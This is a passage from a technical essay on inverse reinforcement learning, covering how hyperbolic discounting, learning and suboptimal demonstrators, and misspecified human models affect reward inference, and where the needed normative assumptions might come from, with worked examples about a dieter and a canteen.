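When the environment does change, the guarantees no longer hold for any of these planners. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions can fit the same behaviour under one set of transition probabilities and be as different as possible under another, even if the probabilities differ in only one state. A small change in those probabilities is enough. Suppose that cake is really worth 1,003 to the woman if she wakes up fresh and −997 if she wakes up sluggish. If the two are equally likely, the average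 is 3, and an observer can't distinguish her from someone who simply values cake at 3. If a new recipe raises the chance of sluggishness from 50% to 51%, the average falls to −17.

I think this result is less alarming than it sounds, because the example needs enormous rewards that happen to cancel out in the original canteen. If the observer can assume that every outcome is worth between −10 and 10, the new recipe can change the average reward of cake by at most 0.14. That range is an assumption about what she wants, but it is fairly safe when she is choosing lunch.

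### People who change their minds

The theorems so far assume exponential discounting. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), Skalse and Abate give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising the next day has −16, and the benefit the day after is 30. She discounts hyperbolically, with k = 1 per day. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she wants to go through with it. The next day, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

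Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. Skalse and Abate show that when people discount in any other way, IRL generally can't recover enough about the reward to identify the optimal policy.

The gym can illustrate this. Suppose that the woman correctly foresees how likely she is to exercise, that she chooses with Boltzmann noise, and that the observer knows both her β (which is 1) and her discount curve. These two reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour:

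| | Joining | Exercising | Later benefit | Chance she joins | Chance she exercises after joining | Total if she does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise pays off | −1 | −16 | 30 | 39% | 27% | 13 |
| Exercise does nothing | −0.33 | −1 | 0 | 39% | 27% | −1.33 |

A helpful system should encourage her to exercise if exercise is worthwhile for her, and leave her alone if it does nothing for her. If she discounted exponentially with a known γ, the system could tell which case applied from her probability of exercising, because that probability would depend on the same weighing of benefits and drawbacks that defines her best policy.

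Another environment could also help here. If a new class brought the benefit on the same day as the effort, she would almost always exercise in the first case but still only 27% of the time in the second. This is why, in the earlier example with a small and a large prize, two changes of mind at different delays were enough to recover k and the ratio of the prizes.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

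More observation might also help if people get better at choosing over time. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before she settles on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, from May 2026, considers an observer who sees such a person's choices but not how much she enjoys them.

If an observer knows only that a person's average regret shrinks towards zero, he can do almost as well as she does by recommending whatever she chose last. When rewards are between 0 and 1 and there are no changing states, his total regret is at most 1 more than hers. But he can't in general learn more than which option is her favourite. The proof uses the case of a person who picks the same option every time. She has no regret if she likes only that option, and none if she likes them all equally, so watching her for longer doesn't show which is true.

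If the observer can assume that a person is Boltzmann-rational and that her own estimates of the rewards converge to the truth, he can estimate the rewards from how often she picks each option. He takes the logarithm of each frequency, subtracts the average of these logarithms and divides by β. With β = 1, if she picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, the estimated rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. If she learns quickly enough, the upper bound on his average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices he observes. The bound is much weaker when she rarely picks some of the options. The observer also has to know β, which determines how noisy her choices will still be once she has finished learning.

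### Demonstrators who never become optimal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the Boltzmann model. The observer instead states an upper limit on how much value each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, and keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Each extra demonstrator can only shrink this set, and if the limits are correct, the true reward function always stays in it.

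Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the rewards that make the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators' strengths together cover enough of the task. They tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal. They scored an inferred reward function by how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under it, so zero is perfect. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With maximum entropy IRL, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and most of them walked past most of the portals.

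They found a similar pattern when they trained a language model on arithmetic problems from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools. With all five demonstrators, the model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one about 75% of the time. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32% across the different numbers of demonstrators tested, which is worse than guessing.

This is good evidence that extra demonstrators can make up for one another's ignorance. But the inferred rewards depend heavily on the declared limits, and the dieter's purchases can't show which limit is right for her. Suppose the rewards of buying a doughnut and abstaining are both at least zero and add up to 1. If she wants only to abstain, buying on 90% of days loses her 0.9 a day on average. A limit of 0.1 rules this out whether or not she regrets the doughnuts, while a limit of 0.9 or more allows every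 possible reward function.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring the method's performance. That seems reasonable for arithmetic, where someone can check the answers.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful new theorem would cover a family of planners that real people might plausibly belong to. It would have to let a person's impatience, false beliefs and carelessness all be unknown at once and vary between situations. The family would also have to exclude reversed pairs by assumption. The theorem would specify which environments an observer needs in order to separate these traits from her rewards, and how many observations he needs in each.

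Researchers would also need to check whether people's behaviour fits the assumed family of models. Ghosal and colleagues told people which rewards to pursue, and researchers could similarly pay participants for reaching certain squares in a grid. A second team that didn't know the payments would infer them from behaviour in two environments that pass Rolland and colleagues' test. If the inferred rewards were wrong despite plenty of data, the assumed family would be wrong. Otherwise, the team could vary the time pressure, the delays and the difficulty of the controls to find out when the method fails.

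Researchers can't set the dieter's reward at the bakery by paying her, because she already has her own wants. They could still infer a reward from her choices in two shops and use it to predict her choice in a third. A failed prediction would be evidence against their planner, but a successful one wouldn't show whether she wants the doughnuts.

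## How far a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward

Even a planner that predicted the dieter's choices in a third shop would be wrong in some details. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people's behaviour differs detectably from data simulated with the standard models, and they doubt that anyone will ever write an error-free model of a person. They write that the problem may be manageable if a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward, but may be practically insurmountable if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward.

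### A good fit can hide a bad model

In a 2017 blog post, Steinhardt and Evans warned that a model can get better at predicting what people do without inferring what they want any more accurately. They added that psychological biases are not the only source of misspecification in IRL, meaning a mismatch between the assumed model and how a person really decides. For example, observers often have only a short record of each person. Someone who watches a woman during her first week at the gym sees her effort before it has brought any benefit, and may conclude that she enjoys lifting weights.

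To ask what a small error does, one needs a measure of how wrong a model is. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over what a person does of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the predicted one. Suppose the dieter wants to abstain by a margin of ln 9. Given that reward, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts a purchase on 10% of days, but she buys on 90%, so the divergence is

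0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.9) = 1.76

A model that predicted purchases on 85% of days would have a divergence of only 0.01. With a divergence of 1.76, the noise model is badly wrong about the dieter, but nobody can calculate that figure without knowing that she wants to abstain.

### A tiny bias that ruins the inference

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study models that are nearly right. In their setting, the reward depends on one or more unknown numbers, θ. The observer picks the θ that makes the behaviour most probable under his assumed model, and his error is the squared distance between that θ and the true one. They assume that the right model would give a unique θ, which sets aside the ambiguities of the previous section.

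Their first result is that a small error in the model can greatly distort the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every θ, but whose true θ is very far from the one the observer infers.

In one example, an action is any number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a bottle of dressing that a woman pours on her salad. A θ near 0 means she likes little dressing and a θ near 1 means she likes a lot. She is exactly Boltzmann-rational unless θ is below 0.001, in which case she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pour an amount within one tiny interval near the top of the scale. The observer sees a single salad with that much dressing and infers a θ close to 1, when the true value is close to 0.

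If the interval is a trillionth of the scale wide, she pours that amount only about 0.06% of the time, and the divergence from the model is about 0.01. So an observer who records that amount has also been very unlucky. Hong and colleagues tried to rule out bad luck by requiring each recorded action to be the most likely one, but with continuous actions a tall, thin spike in probability density can be the most likely point and still contain almost no probability. They concede that the construction is adversarial, because it places the demonstrator's quirks at exactly the actions in the data.

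According to the theorem, the squared error is more than half of the largest possible. The argument supports only a quarter, since an observer who infers 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can be off by at most 0.5, which gives a squared error of at most 0.25, but that is still a large error.

### When the error stays small

The second result gives a condition under which this can't happen. If both the demonstrator's policy and the assumed model are "strongly log-concave" in θ, then on average

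(inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2 / c) × D

Here D is the divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the model's prediction at the true θ, averaged over the states she visits. The condition is that, for every action in every state, the logarithm of the action's probability plotted against θ must curve downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c, so the curve can have only one peak.

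Hong and colleagues explain the single peak with an example about ice cream. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never lead her to prefer vanilla. More generally, once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it must not become more attractive as θ rises further.

With unlimited data, it is enough for the observer's own model to meet the condition. Let L(θ) be the average log-probability that the model gives to her actions. The observer picks the θ that maximizes L. Since L curves downward at a rate of at least c, its maximum exceeds its value at the true θ by at least c/2 times the squared error. No model can give her actions a higher average log-probability than their true probabilities do, and that highest possible average is exactly D above L at the true θ. So c/2 times the squared error is at most D.

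The bound weakens as c shrinks, and the ice cream example gives no information about c. In the Boltzmann model of cake and salad with β = 1, the curvature at a given reward gap is the probability of cake times the probability of salad. If the observer considers gaps of up to 3 in either direction, c is 0.045 and the multiplier 2/c is about 44. If he considers gaps of up to 10, the multiplier is about 44,000. Someone whose reward for cake is 10 higher almost never takes salad, so the observer can barely tell from her choices whether her preference is large or enormous.

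Some ordinary planners also have more than one peak. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid where going up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, and is the best move when θ is at most 4 or at least 6. An observer who sees a person go up must consider both very low and very high values of θ, and a small error in his model could decide which he picks. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that the condition is opaque and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when to expect it to hold. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relied on the bound where the condition fails could infer catastrophically bad rewards without knowing it.

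They also bound D for two biases, false beliefs about transitions and short-sightedness. Both bounds grow in proportion to the size of the bias, but they can be large even when the bias is small. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98, the bound on D is 500 for a person whose true factor is 0.97. A model that gave a one-in-a-million chance to something she always does would have a divergence of only 14. The paper's optimism therefore rests mainly on its experiments.

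### Tests in grids and on Lunar Lander

In the first experiments, a simulated person crossed a small grid where 30% of moves went astray. A distant goal was worth 3, a nearer stopping point was worth 1, and lava trapped anyone who fell into it. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal, and assumed the person was noisily optimal. Hong and colleagues made the person increasingly biased. In one version she underestimated how often moves went astray, so she headed for the goal too readily. In another she was short-sighted and settled for the nearer reward. In all three layouts, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

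They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, the game that Reddy and colleagues used to study false beliefs about physics. The observer had to infer the landing pad's horizontal position from how simulated pilots flew. These pilots either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed them sideways or hadn't finished learning the game.

For the final test, the researchers recruited ten people to play the game. The players often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, apparently because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers pooled these games and trained one policy to imitate them. The observer's model mixed this human policy with a near-optimal one. As the share of the human policy rose, the divergence and the reward error both fell, and a small divergence never came with a very inaccurate inferred reward.

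These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy in two ways. The observer had only one number to infer each time, so most of the ambiguities that IRL normally faces couldn't arise. And in the test with people, the model was improved by mixing in the right answer, which is the only method certain to reach the truth. A researcher improving a model of real people might add the wrong bias instead, as could easily happen with the student who missed his deadline. Chan and colleagues' simulations give reason for both encouragement and caution, since a roughly right bias usually helped but the default assumption could be worse than having no data.

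### Exactly which errors are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) let the reward be almost any function and asked which wrong models of the demonstrator would still allow an observer with unlimited data to infer a reward as good as the true one. The weaker of their two standards for "as good" requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

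| Assumed model | Harmless errors, if only the best policies matter | Harmless errors, if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as the demonstrator takes the best actions most often in every state | A wrong β |
| Causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus for random choices |

In the first row, the observer assumes that the demonstrator is optimal and takes whatever she does to be best, so he is right only if she is optimal. The Boltzmann model does much better. Suppose a woman values salad most, then cake, then soup, but picks salad on 50% of days, soup on 30% and cake on 20%. A Boltzmann-rational person with her tastes would pick cake more often than soup, but an observer who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational still infers correctly that she values salad most. He wrongly infers that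 she prefers soup to cake, but this matters only when salad is unavailable.

The middle row also shows the limit of treating mistakes as noise. If a taxi driver usually takes the best turn, the Boltzmann model will still recover his best route, however systematic his mistakes are. The dieter doesn't meet this condition because what she does most often at the bakery isn't what is best for her.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the weaker standard. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that *nearly* right values would lead to a similar reward, but they left the question open because their framework could only classify two reward functions as equivalent or not.

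### Nearly right discount factors

Their 2024 paper replaces this with a distance between reward functions. It first removes shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes, since neither can affect the ranking of policies. It then rescales both rewards to the same size and compares them. The distance ranges from 0, when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

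Skalse and Abate find that the presumption was wrong by this measure. However small the error in the discount factor, some reward function fits the behaviour perfectly but is at least 0.5 away from the true one. This holds for every model that ignores shaping, including all three in the table, and for every environment where actions affect what happens next. They find this surprising because published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary fairly widely.

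The canteen shows how it happens. The woman enjoys cake by 2 more than salad, a sluggish day costs her 5, her discount factor is 0.9, and she picks cake on 44% of days. The observer assumes a factor of 0.91. One reward function that then fits her choices exactly has her enjoying cake by 454.75 more than salad and losing 1,000 on a sluggish day. But with her real discount factor, that reward function favours cake by 454.75 − 450 = 4.75, when in fact she is slightly better off with salad. An error of 0.01, multiplied by an enormous cost of sluggishness, has reversed the ranking. (A system that also *planned* with 0.91 would serve her salad after all, because in this canteen the two mistakes cancel.)

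Wrong transition probabilities distort the inferred reward in the same way, through huge rewards that nearly cancel out, as in the example of the new cake recipe. Skalse and Abate point to an algorithm by Viano and colleagues that is meant to reduce this effect.

As with the recipe, the observer can limit the distortion by assuming that every reward lies between −10 and 10. A sluggish day can then lower her reward by at most 20, and an error of 0.01 in the discount factor shifts the apparent gap between the lunches by at most 0.1. That can reverse his conclusion only if she picks each lunch between about 47.5% and 52.5% of the time. It helps even more if he also watches her in a second environment, the canteen with the lighter cake. The wrong discount factor then only makes him infer that a sluggish day lowers her reward by 4.95 instead of 5.

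This explains much of the disagreement between the two groups. Hong and colleagues assumed that the right model would identify θ. In the canteen, a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward once a second environment has removed the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate allowed for all the ambiguity that a single environment leaves, and a small error in the model can make harmless ambiguity harmful.

### Two ways of measuring a wrong reward

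The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as a large error. Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in the observed policy can make the inferred reward almost as wrong as possible. For any model where small changes in reward lead to small changes in behaviour, including the Boltzmann and causal entropy models, two policies can be arbitrarily close while their corresponding reward functions are almost 1 apart, the maximum distance.

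With β = 1, a woman who picks cake on 50.1% of days likes it better than salad by 0.004, and one who picks it on 49.9% of days likes salad better by the same amount. An observer whose model is slightly off, or who hasn't watched for long enough, could easily mistake one for the other. The two rewards rank the lunches in opposite orders, so Skalse and Abate's distance between them is 1, the maximum, while Hong and colleagues' squared error is 0.000064.

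Skalse and Abate criticise squared distance because it can be tiny when two rewards lead to opposite choices and huge when they lead to the same ones, as happens if one multiplies every reward by a hundred. The criticism is fair, but their own distance has the reverse fault. Under it, serving the wrong lunch to someone who hardly cares counts as the worst possible mistake, even though either woman loses only 0.004 a day when the system confuses the two.

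The observer can't tell whether 0.004 is small without knowing how carefully she chooses, because her choices alone don't separate β from the scale of the reward. Hong and colleagues' measure is therefore more useful when he knows the noise level and wants to avoid serious mistakes, and Skalse and Abate's is safer when he doesn't know it. Neither directly measures what a person would lose if a system acted on the inferred reward.

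### A wrong noise level

Villin and colleagues measure that loss when the observer is wrong only about the noise parameter β. The observer then infers the true reward multiplied by the ratio of the true β to the assumed β. Skalse and Abate count this rescaling as harmless because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Villin and colleagues count it as a loss because they score a policy by its reward plus a bonus for randomness, so a system that overestimates every reward acts with too little randomness.

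Their upper limit on the loss is

(true β / assumed β − 1)² × a constant

where the constant depends on the true reward and the environment. A ratio of 1.1 gives 0.01 times the constant, and a ratio of 2 gives 1 times the constant, so a mismatch ten times as large costs up to a hundred times as much. Suppose that the woman likes cake better than salad by 1 and the assumed β is 1. The constant is then 0.20, so the limits are 0.002 and 0.20. The actual losses are about 0.001 and 0.07.

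More demonstrations don't remove this loss, but it is slight when the mismatch is small, so the noise level is one of the safest things to get wrong. However, Villin and colleagues assume a small mismatch, and a ratio of 2 may be too large. Their result also holds only if the ratio is the same everywhere, which it isn't for someone who chooses more carefully in one canteen than in another.

### Options the person never considered

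An observer can correctly model how a person plans and still be wrong about which options she was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She never notices the plain bag beside it, which is cheaper and contains more. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

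They tested several kinds of this mistake in simulated grids with lava and a goal. The simulated person always demonstrated the best route she knew, but the robot was wrong about which routes she knew. They measured how much worse the robot did than one that knew her real options. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change its plan.

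Some mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose the best route is among those a person knows, but the robot assumes she has too few options or too many. If assuming the small set when the large one is real makes the robot do worse, the reverse mistake makes it do better by the same amount. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is exactly zero if both mistakes are equally likely and she would pick the same route from either set. The errors don't cancel for an observer who always errs in the same direction, for example by assuming that shoppers see everything on the shelf.

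The worst losses came when only the robot knew about the best option and the person also had options the robot didn't know about. These losses could be about ten times as large as the largest losses from the most similar kinds of mistake. In the canteen, for example, the observer thinks the woman chose from cake, salad and soup, but she couldn't see the cake or salad and was choosing between soup and yesterday's pizza. When she takes the soup, the observer concludes that she prefers it to cake and salad, though she likes both of them more.

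Such mistakes can look minor. In one test the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people tend to hear "goal" as the place where a task finishes. She therefore missed a better route, which avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and demonstrated a long one that crossed some lava. The robot assumed she had considered the better route and rejected it, so it inferred badly wrong rewards.

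### A test that could decide between the two views

Researchers could make Hong and colleagues' experiments much harder without changing their basic design. They would pay people for many features of a task at once, so that the observer had dozens of numbers to infer, and record people's behaviour in enough environments to identify every number. They would then fit the models that psychologists propose, from crude to detailed. Because the researchers set the payments, they would know the true reward and could calculate how far each model diverged from people's behaviour at that reward. A system would then optimise each inferred reward in a new environment, and the researchers would measure how much of the payment it lost.

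If the loss fell steadily as the models improved, Hong and colleagues' optimism would hold for real biases and realistic rewards. If better models often gave worse rewards, Skalse and Abate's worst cases would be common. Shah and colleagues' most flexible network predicted behaviour best but inferred worthless rewards, so a better fit can come with a worse reward. Nobody has shown whether this also happens as a model gets closer to how a person really decides.

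The theory still lacks a limit on how much value a person would lose, for rewards within a plausible range, when the model is wrong in several ways at once. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible reward functions, and Hong and colleagues suggest studying ambiguity and model error together. As Skalse and Abate warn, a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. Somebody also has to choose the restriction before knowing the true reward.

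## Where the missing assumptions could come from

An observer needs a reason beyond the behaviour itself to rule out some planners or some reward functions. It could come from sources such as other people's judgement, evidence from the brain, a theory of how thinking works, or the person's own words.

### People's judgements of irrationality

People agree enough about what counts as a mistake that an observer could use their judgements as data. He could show them thousands of recorded choices, ask which ones went against what the chooser wanted, and train a planner whose errors match their answers. If told that the dieter had joined a slimming club, most people would probably call her purchases lapses.

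Vanessa Kosoy gives a reason to trust such judgements in *The learning-theoretic agenda* (2023). People recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and they behave differently once they learn about it, unless the matter is too minor to bother with. She takes this as a sign that the irrationality isn't part of what they want.

But Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence that these judgements vary. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. In its usual form, the first choice is between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the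 certain million and then the 10% chance of $5 million. If $1 million is worth 1 to someone and $5 million is worth u, these choices require

1 > 0.10u + 0.89, so u < 1.1

0.10u > 0.11, so u > 1.1

Someone who maximises average value can't make both choices. Perhaps one of them is a mistake, or perhaps neither is, because she would hate to miss a sure million. Slovic and Tversky's participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. Kosoy would presumably call those changes corrections, but a participant who had merely given in to the researchers would look the same.

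People also fail to notice some of their own biases, and the order of questions in a survey can change how they describe their values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any way of dividing behaviour into wants and mistakes partly reflects the culture, personality and history of the person judging.

This evidence is strongest for hard cases. It doesn't show that people anywhere would think the spelling bee contestant wanted to misspell the word. A system could rely on judgements that stay the same across countries and question orders, and not interfere where judgements vary. The dieter may be one of the contested cases, since some people would say that a daily doughnut is harmless and that her guilt is the mistake.

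### Two ways to call at poker

An observer might avoid depending on judges by examining how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of Texas Hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Of the 990 pairs Bob could hold, only the other two tens would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, which ends the hand and pays the winner, or fold and give up the hand.

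Alice may want to win money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. She calls, and either of these programs could be the reason:

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
| How she estimates her chance of winning | From the cards | From Bob's manner |
| Her estimate in this hand | About 99.9% | Low, because he seems so sure |
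| Her rule | Call if it is above 50% | Call if it is below 50% |

Someone who could read Alice's program would know which Alice she was, though her call doesn't show it. In this case more behaviour would help too, because the second Alice would fold the same cards if Bob looked nervous. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that, given the normative assumptions we already make about people, we could in practice tell what a human Alice wanted by watching her when she knew Bob's hand.

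Reading the program helps only if its variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose the number in the second program is really the chance that Bob has the better hand, and Alice thinks confident players are bluffing. The same program still produces a low number when Bob seems sure, and Alice still calls when it is below 50%, but now she is trying to win money. An observer could check which event the number tends to predict, but this works less well if Alice reads people badly, because her estimate may then predict neither.

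The parts of a brain have no labels, so the observer needs a theory of what each part is for. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed one for addiction in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004). They argued that addictive drugs disrupt a mechanism the brain uses to forecast pleasure, so that a cue, such as a familiar bar, can make someone take the drug regardless of her preferences. If the smell of the bakery makes the dieter expect far more pleasure than she gets, she buys the doughnut because of a false forecast, and a scientist could in principle measure the error. The scientist would still be assuming that the mechanism's function is to forecast pleasure, and that pleasure is what she wants from a doughnut.

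### Biases as a good use of limited thought

Resource rationality is a more general theory of what the mind's mechanisms are for. Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman set it out in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2015). On this view, people use the way of thinking that gives the best results after accounting for the time and effort it takes, and many biases remain because further thought isn't worth the effort.

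For example, people who estimate an unfamiliar quantity often start from a number they have just heard and adjust it too little. Suppose a woman starts 64 units away from the right answer, and each step of thought halves her error. She loses one point for each unit of error that remains and three points for each step. The first four steps reduce her error by 32, 16, 8 and 4 units. A fifth would reduce it by only 2, too little to make up for the three points, so she stops with an error of 4. The remaining error is always on the side of the number she started from.

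The theory is attractive to an observer because it leaves him no free choice of planner. Once he has picked a reward function and a penalty for each step of thinking, he can use the theory to predict when the person he is observing will stop thinking and how biased she will be. He still can't fully separate the reward from the penalty. If she stops after three steps, she may find thinking harder, with a penalty between 4 and 8 per step, or she may care half as much about being right.

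The theory also requires a goal for the shortcuts to serve. Armstrong and Mindermann object that explaining biases as efficient in our ancestors' environment assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". Eating sugar whenever one finds it was probably an effective rule that took little effort to follow when sugar was rare. That may explain why the dieter buys doughnuts, but it doesn't tell us whether she wants them.

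A defender can instead start from the dieter's own goals and suppose that she has learned shortcuts that serve them in her daily life. The observer then has to test candidate goals against her behaviour, which works only if he has independent evidence of how much time and effort thinking takes her. Otherwise he can explain any behaviour as optimal by supposing that finding a better option would have taken too much thought. Experiments with known rewards could provide some of this evidence, so resource rationality is probably most useful for mistakes that people make because they are hurried or the problem is difficult.

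### Goals that few other policies would serve

Kosoy's proposal doesn't require a theory of how people think. It attributes a goal to an agent if few other policies would serve that goal as well as the agent's own. In *The learning-theoretic agenda*, she says she is arguing the opposite of Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that behaviour alone can't support such attributions.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel define the measure in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They write it with losses, but in terms of a utility function U (an agent's goal, expressed as a number for each outcome) it is

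g = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(agent's policy)]

Here π is a policy drawn at random from some baseline, and U(π) is how well it serves the goal. If one random policy in 1,000 does as well as the agent, g is about 10 bits. *PreDCA*, a summary of a talk by Kosoy, gives the rule for attributing goals:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^−K(U) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(agent's policy)]

Each goal gets a score of g − K(U), where K(U) is the goal's complexity in bits, and each extra bit of score doubles the goal's probability. The complexity penalty keeps out goals like the one a table achieves by being "really good at being the exact table it is now".

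The degenerate pairs are a good test of this rule. Suppose a woman sees 1,000 lunch menus with two dishes each. She picks the healthier dish from 900 of them, and the 100 exceptions are the days when she is sluggish. Suppose also that it takes 50 bits to state the goal of eating the healthier dish, and 70 bits to state her whole policy, because a simple rule covers the exceptions. One possible baseline decides every lunch by a coin toss. Another is the usual simplicity prior, which favours simpler policies. The approximate results are:

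| Goal | Bits to state it | Score against coin tosses | Score against simple policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doing exactly what she does | 70 | 930 | 0 |
| Avoiding everything she does | 70 | −70 | −70 |
| The healthier dish | 50 | 485 | 0 |
| The less healthy dish | 50 | −50 | −50 |

The rule handles reversed signs well. Almost any policy would give her more unhealthy dishes than her own does, so the goal of getting unhealthy dishes scores badly against either baseline. A preference for simplicity could not achieve this by itself.

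The rule does less well with the other degenerate pairs. If her behavior is compared with coin tosses, the highest-scoring goal is to do exactly what she does, so the rule counts her lapses on sluggish days as part of what she wants. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* recommends a simplicity baseline, but then the sensible goal only ties with wanting nothing, because "find the policy that best serves this goal" is a short program. In an environment as simple as a canteen, the best policy for a goal is hardly more complex than the goal, so a random simple policy is fairly often the best one.

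A reader of *The learning-theoretic agenda* raised a similar problem in the comments. Kosoy replied that she considers the version without computing limits a toy model, and that a realistic one would count computing time as well as length.

Chess shows why that might work. The aim of the game takes perhaps 100 bits to state, but strong play takes a lot of computing. If the baseline has a 2^−10,000 probability of producing a policy as good as a certain player's, the goal of winning scores 10,000 − 100 = 9,900. If goals are also penalized for computing time, the goal of making exactly the moves she makes scores about zero, because its penalty is about as large as the one for running her policy. The proposal therefore looks most promising for goals that are easy to state and hard to achieve, and less so for goals like choosing a healthy lunch, which isn't hard in this way.

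The chance of buying at least 90 doughnuts in 100 days by tossing a coin is about 1 in 65,000 trillion, so wanting doughnuts gets a g of 56 bits and wanting to abstain gets about zero. The noise model gives the same answer. The rule could favour abstaining only if the record also showed her paying for the slimming club and taking detours around the bakery.

Even a high score doesn't single out one goal. Kosoy had conjectured that it nearly would, but a reader asked whether one could slightly change a goal in situations that the agent never brings about. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested repairs.

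### Charity towards strangers

The rule excludes reversed goals by assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption, so Kosoy's proposal is better understood as a candidate for the missing assumption than as a refutation of their theorem.

Philosophers call a similar assumption the principle of charity. Donald Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) considers someone trying to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. Suppose the speaker says "mip" whenever it rains. He may mean that it is raining and be right, or mean that it is dry and be wrong every time. The interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what his words mean, and vice versa. Davidson proposed assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards.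 He thought interpreters had to assume this, because we would have no reason to say that a creature had beliefs at all if we couldn't interpret it this way.

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asked how the complete physical facts about a man could determine his beliefs, his desires and the meaning of his words. He required an interpretation to make the man's behaviour reasonable and to give him the beliefs and desires he ought to have, which are roughly those we would have had after living his life. The first requirement is not enough, because any behaviour is perfectly reasonable for someone whose only goal is to do whatever she does. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis described a man who wants a long life, unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. If he wasn't born on a Monday, this desire would make him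 act just like anyone else, and charity is our only reason not to attribute it to him.

Most IRL methods place far more restrictions on the planner than on the reward function, so Lewis's principle of charity could help by restricting the reward function too. But charity is much better at excluding bizarre desires than at choosing between ordinary ones, such as liking doughnuts and wanting to be healthy, which are both common. It also relies on what the interpreter finds reasonable, which brings back the problem of differences between cultures.

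### What people say they want

The observer could also ask the dieter, which seems simpler than any of this. She can talk about choices nobody has seen her make and say which of two conflicting desires she would rather act on. But how much he should learn from her answer depends on his model of her other behaviour.

Suppose people who want to abstain are a thousand times as likely as others to say so. If the dieter says so, the log-likelihood in favour of her wanting to abstain rises by ln 1,000, or 6.9. Under the noise model, her 90 purchases in 100 days count for about 176 against it, so her statement makes almost no difference. It matters a great deal if the model allows for impatience, because a mild pleasure with little later harm and a strong pleasure with a lot of later harm then predict her purchases equally well, and her statement favours the second by a thousand to one.

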